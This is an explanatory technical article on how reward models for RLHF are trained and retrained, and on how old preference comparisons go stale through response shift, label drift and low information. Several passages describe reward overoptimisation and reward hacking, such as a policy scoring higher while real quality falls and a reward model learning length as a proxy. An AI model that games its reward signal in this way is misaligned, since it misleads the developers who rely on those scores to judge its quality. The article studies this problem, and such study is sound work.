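# Old preference comparisons in reward-model training: how they go stale and how to weight them

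## How reward models are trained and retrained on comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Companies that build chat assistants use reward models because people can easily recognise qualities such as helpfulness or tact in an answer, but those qualities are very hard to write down as a formula. The companies ask people to judge a sample of answers, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then use its scores to train the assistant on far more answers than anyone could read. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant's language model is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever picks the actions. Here, each action is a response.

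The method took its present form in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which tested it on simulated control tasks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes using it to retrain a chat assistant roughly once a week. Each retraining adds to the stock of judgements about responses from earlier versions of the policy, and developers have to decide how much weight to give them.

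### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response a judge preferred. Developers could ask for marks out of ten instead, but the 2017 experiments found that people choose between two options much more consistently than they give absolute scores. The label is only relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be wrong, and that the preferred one is merely better than the other.

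To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers y1 to y2 is then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference counts, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability, and a single score means little by itself. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

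Training then looks for parameters that make the recorded labels probable. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

and training lowers its average over the whole set. Suppose a reward model currently gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5, which implies a 73% chance that a judge picks A. If the judge did pick A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge picked B, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31. The slope of the loss, which sets how hard a training step pushes the two scores apart, is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Had A led by 4 and the judge picked A, the push would be under 0.02.

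Labels are noisy, and readers should take this into account when interpreting a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labellers closely, found 77% agreement between researchers and labellers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model, gives 63% accuracy for the helpfulness reward model on the company's own helpfulness test set, and 81% on pairs where the annotator had marked one response as significantly better.

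### One round

A round is one cycle of collecting comparisons, training the reward model and training the policy. A round normally starts from a language model that developers have fine-tuned to imitate good example answers.

1. Sample pairs. The policy generates two responses to each prompt. For Llama 2, annotators wrote the prompts, and the two responses came from different variants of the model with different randomness settings, so that the pair would not be near-duplicates.
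2. Label them. A judge picks the better response, sometimes with a note of how much better it is.
3. Fit the reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Meta's team made one pass over the data, because longer training led to overfitting.
4. Train the policy. The policy generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses. No person looks at anything in this step.

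In the fourth step the policy does not train on the raw score. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives response y to prompt x, π_start(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the current policy gives a response with probability 0.02 and the starting model gives it with probability 0.001, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3, so a β of 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.3. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model rarely gives.

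Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. How much the penalty helps is less clear, because Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that it was unnecessary.

### Overoptimisation

The second reason points to the main weakness of a single round. The reward model has seen only responses from the starting policy, but the fourth step steadily produces different ones. The score then keeps rising while the quality that people would see stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as a problem of distribution shift.

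Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference ones. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse. For the most heavily trained policies, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of Meta's social chat models. Version 12 beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts according to the reward model for user traffic, but on only 43.7% according to the reward model for internal test conversations. Successful versions had scored between 50% and 65% on the user-traffic model. In a week-long trial with real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other was 2.9% lower. Engagement is only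 a stand-in for quality, but the company wanted to raise it, and the user-traffic model had given a high score to a version that failed to do so. The team now aims for a win rate near 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

Measuring overoptimisation like this requires many fresh human judgements for every point on the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a small model and used the gold model to track true quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture fully, and that using a much larger gold model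 imitates this shortfall.

Gao and colleagues used this set-up to fit formulas to the rise and fall of the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, the gold score follows d(a − bd). For reinforcement learning, it follows d(a − b log d). The constants a and b depend on the sizes of the reward model and its training set. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. More comparisons generally raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. A KL penalty did not change the gold score reached at a given d. It acted much like stopping early, though the team warned that this finding might depend on their settings. If it holds, a penalty can keep the policy near the region where the reward model is reliable, but extending that region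 requires new data.

### Repeating the round

Developers retrain reward models on new comparisons because a reward model trained only on early data can lead the policy astray. In the 2017 experiments, maximising the score from such a model led to behaviour the paper calls "bizarre". *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the repeated procedure as an algorithm. In round k, the policy from round k − 1 generates pairs of responses, and a judge labels them. Developers combine the new batch with earlier ones according to some rule, train a new reward model on the result, and then train the policy against that reward model. In the most robust version, the policy also returns to its starting point each round, so almost everything learned in earlier rounds carries over only through the comparisons that developers choose to keep.

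How often to collect new labels is a judgement call. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting too often wastes information in the existing labels, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

Data is on-policy when it comes from the policy in its current state and off-policy when it comes from anything else, including an earlier version of the same policy. Lambert notes that practitioners use the term loosely for comparisons and usually count responses from the current family of models as on-policy. A comparison can therefore start out on-policy and become off-policy as the policy changes. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint once on prompts from the latest model's conversations and once on prompts from earlier versions'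 conversations, and the recent prompts gave 10.6% more engagement depth. Their test varied the prompts for policy training, not the comparisons, so it bears only indirectly on old labels.

Two things can change between rounds. Response shift is a change in the responses the policy produces, while the standard for judging them stays the same. Label drift is a change in which response people would prefer in the same pair. Casper and colleagues observe that human preferences evolve over time, and a company can also change its instructions. Nie and colleagues adjusted their annotation guidelines after version 12 began to overuse emojis. An annotator following the new guidelines might well reverse an earlier verdict on the same pair.

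A comparison is stale when either change has affected it. Gold-model experiments cover only one of the two changes, because a fixed gold model always labels the same pair the same way and so cannot show label drift unless the experimenter alters it midway.

### Which comparisons to retrain on

By round k the developers hold k batches. Whatever they do with them, the training loss has the form

L = w1·L1 + w2·L2 + … + wk·Lk,

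where Lj is the average log loss on batch j and the weights add up to one. Training on the new batch only means setting wk to 1 and the rest to 0. Training on everything so far gives each batch a weight in proportion to its size. Any other setting is a weighted mixture, and the mixing ratio is the share of weight that goes to old and to new comparisons.

Pooling all the comparisons weights training towards older data. With equal batches, the newest has half the weight in round two and a quarter in round four, while the policy keeps changing. Bai and colleagues had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from their first model and 52,000 from a second stage, then collected 22,000 from the models they were updating weekly. In a simple pool, the last group gets 19% of the weight. Training the reward model also takes more compute every round. Pooling is common nonetheless. Stiennon and colleagues and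 Nie and colleagues both retrained on all the data they had accumulated, and Wolf and colleagues found pooling the best option in their simulations.

Training on the new batch alone would match the data to the policy's current outputs and the judges' current views, but the batch is small because labels are slow and expensive to get. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeller hours on their training set. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over some six weeks and much of the early material likely to be discarded for poor quality. Anthropic took about five weeks to gather its 22,000 recent comparisons, or some 4,400 a week, when it already had 96,000 older ones. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A week's batch at Anthropic's pace would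 contain only about twice that number.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that, between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. On that trend, cutting a pool of 64,000 down to its latest 16,000 would lower accuracy by roughly 2% if the old comparisons were as informative as the new. Discarding the old comparisons therefore improves accuracy only if their staleness lowers it by more than that.

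## How an old comparison loses its value

Response shift and label drift can both make a reward model less accurate, but only label drift makes some of the labels on old pairs wrong. A pair with neither problem can still add almost nothing to training because the reward model already ranks it correctly and with confidence. Developers who treat these three problems as one can easily choose a remedy that doesn't fix the one they have.

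### Response shift

Suppose that 70% of judges prefer response A in one pair. If the reward model predicts that A wins with probability q, its average loss on the pair is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the whole training loss has this form. It equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the judges' true choice probabilities and the model's predictions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

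If some setting of the parameters predicts every pair correctly, it brings every term of the loss to zero, so the weights on the pairs don't matter. Old pairs with correct labels then cause no bias in the limit of unlimited data. This holds only for pairs in the data, so predictions about other responses depend on how the model generalises.

With limited data, old pairs are still sound but may be inefficient. Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the inputs change and the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, and response shift is a case of it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied models that can represent the true rule. They proved that ordinary unweighted training on old data comes within a constant factor of the best result that any method can get from those data. The error on new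 inputs scales as

Tr(I_new I_old⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of old samples, Tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and the matrices I_old and I_new (the Fisher information) measure how tightly samples from each distribution pin down the parameters. In their linear regression example with 100 unit-variance features, the trace is 100 if the inputs have not moved. It is 200 if their average has moved by a distance of 10, and 1,000 if it has moved by 30. In that last case developers would need about ten times as many old samples for the same accuracy.

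The conclusion changes under misspecification, when no setting of the parameters reproduces the true preferences everywhere. The reward model then has to make errors somewhere, and training puts them where the data are thin. Ackermann and colleagues build their account of overoptimisation on this point. Let θ_old be the best parameters for responses from the first policy and θ_now the best for responses from the current one. Then

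L_now(θ_old) ≥ L_now(θ_now),

where L_now is the average loss on the current policy's responses. More comparisons from the first policy bring the estimate closer to θ_old, which is the wrong target, so the estimate is inconsistent in the statistical sense. The error carries over into the policy's own updates, and even unlimited data and training need not lead to the best policy.

The inequality is true by definition, so the argument depends on the assumption that the reward model cannot represent the true reward. If it could, and the first policy gave every response a nonzero probability, θ_old would do just as well on the current policy's responses.

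### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true reward depends only on a response's length and equals 3x − x²/2, where x is the length in hundreds of words. Responses of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words then have rewards of 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4 and 2.5. The reward model can represent only straight lines through the origin, r(x) = wx.

The old policy wrote responses of 100, 200 and 300 words, and judges compared each of the three possible pairs equally often. The true gaps are 1.5 (100 against 200 words), 0.5 (200 against 300) and 2 (100 against 300). The slope with the lowest loss satisfies

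[σ(w) − σ(1.5)] + [σ(w) − σ(0.5)] + 2[σ(2w) − σ(2)] = 0,

which gives w ≈ 0.97. Longer is better, as far as this reward model can represent the matter.

The current policy writes responses of 300, 400 and 500 words. Judges prefer the 400-word response to the 500-word one in 82% of cases, because its true score is 1.5 higher. The line fitted to the old comparisons scores the 500-word response 0.97 higher and predicts that it wins 73% of the time. A line fitted to comparisons of the new responses has a slope of −0.97 and ranks the two correctly. Every old label was correct, and adding a million more would not change the old line's slope. Pooling equal amounts of old and new data gives a slope of zero, so the reward model gives every response the same score.

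If the reward model also has a squared term, the old comparisons alone determine both coefficients, and the model correctly places 400 words above 500. But this prediction is sensitive to noise. The model computes the gap between 400 and 500 words as three times the gap between 200 and 300, minus twice the gap between 100 and 200, or 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −1.5. If noise in a small sample changed those two gaps to 0.8 and 1.2, the result would be zero. This sensitivity is the inefficiency that Ge and colleagues' formula measures.

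Ackermann and colleagues ran a simulation with two-dimensional actions, a bumpy reward surface and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate near the first policy's actions but became less accurate as the policy moved away from them, while the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting the reward model to the same data with importance weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three iterations.

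### Whether capacity limits large reward models

Results from a network with four hidden units are a poor guide to one with billions of parameters. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to make most problems "approximately" well-specified. The opposite view, that human preferences are too complex for any finite network, appears in the 2023 work on reward model ensembles. Neither group measured the misfit in a large reward model.

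The language-model experiments by Ackermann and colleagues are weak evidence that capacity matters, even though their weighted method beat standard training with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They raised every weight to the power 0.001, which turns even a millionfold ratio into a factor of about 1.01, so the weights can hardly have corrected a large misfit. They also changed the KL penalty to hold the policy near its most recent version instead of the starting model. In a single-run test with a 1-billion-parameter model, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with two training stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the two-stage gain therefore came from the penalty.

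Other results suggest that the problem is generalisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy straight from comparisons, and the resulting change in each response's probability serves as an implicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward models, using base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the training source, the two did about equally well, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of runs. On data from other sources, both lost accuracy, and the ordinary reward model was ahead in 95% of runs. It also did better when the prompts stayed the same and only the responses were new. A simple shortage of capacity would not explain why two models that fit the old distribution about equally well differ on a new one.

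*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a likely mechanism in its discussion of reward hacking, in which a reward model may learn to use length as a predictor of preference. Suppose that long answers in the old data were nearly always the more complete ones. A large network could represent "longer is better" and "more complete is better" equally well, and the old comparisons would fit both. Reweighting them can help the model distinguish the two rules only if some compare a long, empty answer with a short, complete one. If none do, developers need new comparisons, because the old ones, though harmless here, don't prevent the reward model from learning the wrong rule.

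To separate the effects of capacity from those of generalisation, researchers would have to train reward models of several sizes on the same old pairs, with and without substantial weights, and test them on new responses. The current evidence for a capacity limit in large reward models is weak.

### Single scores and pairwise models

A reward model gives each response a single number, and using a larger network does not remove this restriction. When judges disagree, there may be no set of numbers that matches the group's choices.

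*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three judges and three responses. One judge ranks the responses C > A > B, another B > C > A, and the third A > B > C. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores for the responses can reproduce all three majority preferences.

The scores a reward model learns instead depend on which responses the policy produced. Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the sampling policy. Suppose the policy gives B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each. A then wins 62% of its comparisons on average and C wins 38%, counting a response against itself as a tie, so A gets the higher score. If the policy gives A 80% of the time instead, C wins 62% and A wins 50%, so C gets the higher score even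 though the judges' preferences haven't changed.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that when annotators differ, adding near-duplicates of a response to the data can also substantially change the fitted rewards, though with a single annotator whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fit converges to the true rewards. A pool built up over many rounds may well contain clusters of similar responses, because successive versions of a policy often produce nearly the same output.

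Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and returns the probability that one beats the other. It can return two thirds for every pair in the circle, whichever policy produced the pairs. They then train the policy towards a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. They argue that developers could keep a preference model from round to round and add new data to it, whereas a reward model must be relearned from scratch each time.

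The paper states that reward models in general depend on the sampling distribution, but its theorem applies only where Bradley-Terry scores cannot capture the preferences. Where they can, a sufficiently flexible reward model trained on enough data is no more sensitive to that distribution than a preference model. The preference model's insensitivity assumes perfect representation and unlimited data, and Munos and colleagues accept that the dependence returns with a finite sample or an approximate model. A pairwise network that is too simple would repeat the straight-line error. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also notes that win rates can be determined without the Bradley-Terry assumption only where the data support the relevant pairs.

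A preference model also has more to learn than a reward model. For 100 responses to one prompt, a reward model needs 100 scores, while a fully general preference model needs 4,950 probabilities, one for each pair. Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiments do not settle whether the added generality is worth the extra learning, and they say they did not aim to show that one method was superior.

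The strongest support is theoretical. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far a trained policy can fall short of the best possible average satisfaction among users who disagree. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of that best average to the average the policy achieves. For Nash learning, distortion is about β/2 however the pairs are sampled, where β measures how sharply users' choices follow their real preferences. For RLHF, it can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair can be correlated. The analysis assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that every response has a positive chance of appearing in them. Old data that lack the current policy's responses fail the second assumption.

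### Label drift

Suppose that 80% of judges used to prefer response A to response B, and that only 30% do now. A perfectly flexible reward model trained on both sets of labels converges to their average:

fitted probability that A wins = 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s),

where s is the share of the weight on the old labels. If a developer pools four equal batches and the change came just before the latest, s is 0.75. The reward model then gives A a 68% chance, although 70% of judges now prefer B. The ranking comes right only when s falls below 0.4. More data in the same proportions would not help, and neither would a larger network or a preference model, because the labels themselves conflict.

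*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) lists several causes of drift: new information, a change in who gives the judgements, and social or cultural influence. An answer that names a country's president may become wrong after an election. A change of raters can matter as much as a change of opinion. Some of the disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers was noise, but replacing one group with the other could still change many labels at once. New annotation guidelines, like Meta's, can also change many labels at once.

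Son and colleagues observe that training methods that ignore time treat drift as label noise. Drift can be worse than random noise because it pushes the labels in a particular direction and can put the wrong response ahead. If judges instead press the wrong button 10% of the time, an 80% preference for response A appears as 74%, and A still wins.

Their alternative gives the reward a date. In the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers y1 to y2 at time t is

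σ(r(x, y1, t) − r(x, y2, t)),

and the aim is to learn r at the present time. An old label is evidence about an earlier r, and its usefulness depends on how much r has changed since. Son and colleagues limit the total change in their analysis but allow sudden jumps, and they handle drift with a recency discount. They created the drift in their language-model tests artificially, for example by switching from one labelling reward model to another. The results therefore do not show how fast real judges change.

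Developers can check for drift by asking current judges to relabel a sample of old pairs, then comparing how often the new labels match the old ones with how often judges usually agree. If judges usually agree on 77% of pairs, as they did for Stiennon and colleagues, a similar match rate on the relabelled pairs would be no sign of drift.

### Pairs that the reward model already ranks

Let m be the margin, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

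−σ(−m) × [∇r(x, preferred) − ∇r(x, rejected)],

where ∇r is the direction in parameter space that raises a response's score fastest. The bracket sets the direction of the update and part of its size, and it is small when the two responses are nearly identical to the network. The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the judge did not make. The table shows its size when the label agrees with the model's current ranking, and when it does not.

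| Lead of the higher-scoring response | Predicted chance that it wins | Factor if the label agrees | Factor if the label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.9933 |

If the brackets are of similar size, about 75 agreeing pairs with a lead of 5 match the push of one pair with a lead of 0. Each of them still takes as much computation as any other pair of the same length. In a training batch of 48 old pairs with a lead of 5 and 16 new pairs with a lead of 0, the old pairs take up three quarters of the computation but supply about 4% of the total push.

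When the reward model scores one response 5 points above the other, a label that contradicts that ranking produces a gradient 148 times as large as a label that agrees with it. An outdated label is therefore unusually disruptive on an old pair that the model ranks confidently, though the same pair is harmless if its label still holds.

How informative old pairs are depends on how developers retrain. If they continue training last round's reward model, many old pairs start with large margins and so add little information. The usual recipe instead starts again from a language model, so the new reward model has not yet learned any of the rankings, and old pairs are as informative as new ones until it has. A large margin may also exist only because the old pairs are in the training set.

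Pairs that a reward model ranks confidently can also affect its predictions for other pairs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that under the Bradley-Terry model, predictions become very sensitive to small changes in other learned probabilities when those are close to 0 or 1. Suppose a reward model gives B a 2% chance of beating C and A a 99.99% chance of beating B. A then has a 99.5% chance of beating C. If the 99.99% falls to 98.01%, A's chance of beating C drops to 50.1%. A filter that skipped every pair ranked with more than 98% confidence would skip the pair of A and B in both cases, despite the large difference in A's chance of beating C.

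### Which remedies address which effect

| Remedy | Response shift with a misspecified model | Label drift | Low information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting towards the current policy | Yes, if the old data include responses like the current ones | No, because the weights ignore the labels | No |
| Recency discount | Partly, if older responses are less like current ones | Yes, but some bias remains while old labels keep any weight | Only by chance |
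| Selective replay | Yes, if developers choose pairs that resemble current responses | Only if they can identify outdated labels | Yes, if they skip pairs with large margins |
| Relabelling old pairs | No, because the responses stay the same | Yes | Only where the label changes |
| Lower share of old data in the mix | Partly | Partly | Saves computation if developers process fewer old pairs |
| New comparisons | Yes | Yes, once they outweigh the outdated labels | Yes, if the reward model is unsure about them |
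| Larger reward model | Yes, if capacity is the cause | No | No |
| Pairwise preference model | Only where single scores cannot fit the preferences | No | No |

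## How quickly reward models fall behind

A reward model can lose most of its advantage over guessing within a single round. Few measurements of this have been published. Lambert writes that the need for comparisons from the current policy is "not well documented", although developers widely assume it. The most direct evidence comes from Nie and colleagues, who tested reward models from four dates in late 2024 on comparisons from the same four dates.

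### Meta's four reward models

Each model had trained on all the data Meta's team had collected up to its date. The table gives each model's accuracy on the static-chat comparisons, in which annotators read a finished conversation and ranked alternative versions of the last response by how engaging they were.

| Reward model trained on data up to | Batch of 23 September | Batch of 18 October | Batch of 18 November | Batch of 29 December | All data to 29 December |
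|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.652 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 | 0.720 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 | 0.746 |

The September model ranked 72.5% of the comparisons in its own batch correctly, but only 57.2% of those in the batch dated 25 days later. Guessing gives 50%, so the model had lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Its accuracy then changed little, at 55.8% on the November batch and 57.5% on the December one. The loss came with the first unseen batch and did not grow with age, so a reward model's age in weeks looks like a poor guide to how stale it is.

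Comparing scores within a column is safer than comparing them along a row, because each column uses the same pairs, while some batches may be harder than others. In the December column, the model trained on everything through November reached 61.9%, and the model also trained on the December batch reached 74.2%. Across the three later batches, adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on it by 12 to 17 points. More old data helped much less. On the October, November and December batches, the latest model not trained on that batch scored 57.2%, 55.7% and 61.9%, respectively.

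Keeping the old data did no visible harm. Accuracy on the September batch started at 72.5%, then was 71.5%, 73.2% and 74.2% as newer data was added. Nie and colleagues call these gains small and suggest that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

Older models' accuracy fell closer to chance on interactive-chat comparisons, for which annotators talked to a character and judged its responses after each turn. The September model scored 60.8% on its own batch but only 50.0% to 51.3% on the three later ones, about what guessing would achieve. The October model fell from 64.4% to 51.0% and 52.1% on the two later ones, and the November model fell from 62.8% to 54.6% on the December batch. The December model scored between 63.1% and 66.9% on all four. The team attributes the near-random results to the dynamic nature of live conversation. One likely reason is that the assistant's earlier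 replies become part of the prompt, so a new policy changes the prompts as well as the responses.

### What Meta's table leaves open

The table is good evidence that a reward model needs new comparisons, but it doesn't show whether the old ones helped. The pooled model scored 74.2% on December, but the table has no model trained on the December batch alone, or with less weight on older batches, to compare it with. A model trained without the old data might have scored 70% or 77%.

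Nie and colleagues attribute the batches' compatibility to deliberately keeping their annotation guidelines consistent and adjusting them only when the product required it. This is plausible, since labels conflict when the standard changes. But they had no second set of batches with changing guidelines to compare against, and their own guidelines were not completely fixed, as the later change over emojis shows.

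The table is also compatible with some label drift, because it scores the old batches against their old labels. The December model's 74.2% on the September batch measures how well it reproduces September's judgements, which today's annotators might no longer share. A 70-billion-parameter network could apply an old standard to responses that look old and a new standard to responses that look new, so conflict would appear only where the two kinds of response overlap.

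The drop on new batches can't be attributed entirely to changes in the policy. Versions 9 and 10 introduced image generation, and the annotators' questions changed as new failures appeared. Some responses came from a pool of models, and others from rewriting prompts that experts designed. Comparisons within a batch may also share annotators and topics, which would raise a model's score on its own batch even if nothing had drifted.

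### Earlier evidence from Llama 2 and GPT-2

Meta's 2023 paper *Llama 2* warns that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the latest model's responses, and advises collecting new comparisons before each round of tuning. Meta collected 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and held out 1,000 examples from each for testing. Accuracy generally rose as the batches accumulated and had not levelled off by the end. This supports collecting more data, but it doesn't show that fresher data helps, because the later reward models had data that was both more plentiful and fresher.

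A fall in accuracy across these batches need not mean the reward model has gone stale. As the chat model improved, annotators marked a growing share of pairs as nearly tied, and Meta asked them for harder prompts over time. The helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs with a "significantly better" response, 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of near-ties. If an early batch contained these four kinds in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a later batch reversed them, the same reward model would score 70% on the first and 62% on the second, even though its accuracy on each kind of pair had not changed.

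Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues compared fresh and old data more directly in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. In the offline condition, labellers judged only responses from the starting model. In the online condition, they also judged responses from the policy as it trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels collected so far.

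In two style tasks, the policy had to continue a passage of fiction, cheerfully in the first and with vivid description in the second. With 5,000 labels each, the online policy won 50% of head-to-head judgements on the first task and 52% on the second, so fresh data made almost no difference. On summarisation, with 60,000 labels, it won 64% on Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% on news articles. These results are noisy. On Reddit posts, the policy with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, although both used online data, so two training runs can evidently differ by this much for reasons that have little to do with the labels.

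It is uncertain why the style tasks needed no fresh data. The team suggests that they required very little data overall. It also held the policy to a fixed KL divergence from the starting model on these tasks, which limited how far the responses could move from the ones people had labelled. Even the online data came disproportionately from early versions of the policy, because the team scheduled three quarters of the additional labels for the first half of training.

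Ziegler and colleagues got fresh labels by collecting them online, but label quality suffered. The online summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries, which suggests that some labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues say that online collection made quality control harder, and that they failed to detect and penalise this shortcut. They recommended collecting labels in separate rounds instead, which is essentially what developers of later chat assistants did.

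### Tests on responses from other models

More recent experiments vary the model that writes the responses instead of the time period. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied language models fine-tuned to pick the better of two responses to a question. They sorted the models that wrote the responses into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so the labels came from an answer key, which rules out label drift. The training sets from the two groups used the same questions and had 70,000 examples each.

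On the maths problems, every judge trained on weaker models' responses was less accurate on stronger models' responses. This may partly be because the new pairs were harder, but the team also compared judges on the same pairs. Training on the stronger models' responses improved accuracy in every case, by up to 4.3 points for one 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.6 points for a 24-billion-parameter one. The larger judge gained more, so size alone may not prevent staleness. Judges trained on the stronger responses also nearly matched, and sometimes beat, judges trained on the weaker ones when both were tested on the weaker responses.

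Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the weaker responses first and then on the stronger ones. For two of the three base models, this almost closed the gap with judges trained only on the stronger responses. Nearly all judges did worse on questions missing from their training data, even when the same models wrote the responses. New prompts can therefore make a reward model look stale even when the policy has not changed. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically by splitting coverage into a prompt component and a policy component.

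In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) looked at the policies that result from mismatched reward models. In their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward model's base | Comparisons it trained on | Benchmark score | Policy's score after training |
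|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (same family as the policy) | Tulu data, alone or with Skywork data | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Skywork data only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu data, alone or with Skywork data | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The table omits three deliberately poor reward models.) The reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the weakest policies. But the last row is weak evidence about old comparisons, because the Llama-based models had trained on the same kinds of data as the successful ones and differed in the network they started from. The Skywork row is closer to the problem of stale data, since the base model matched the policy and the comparisons did not. The loss there was one to four points. When the developers combined Skywork with Tulu data, the policies scored 59.8 to 60.4, as well as with Tulu data alone. As in Meta's table,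 mismatched comparisons did no visible harm when matching ones were included.

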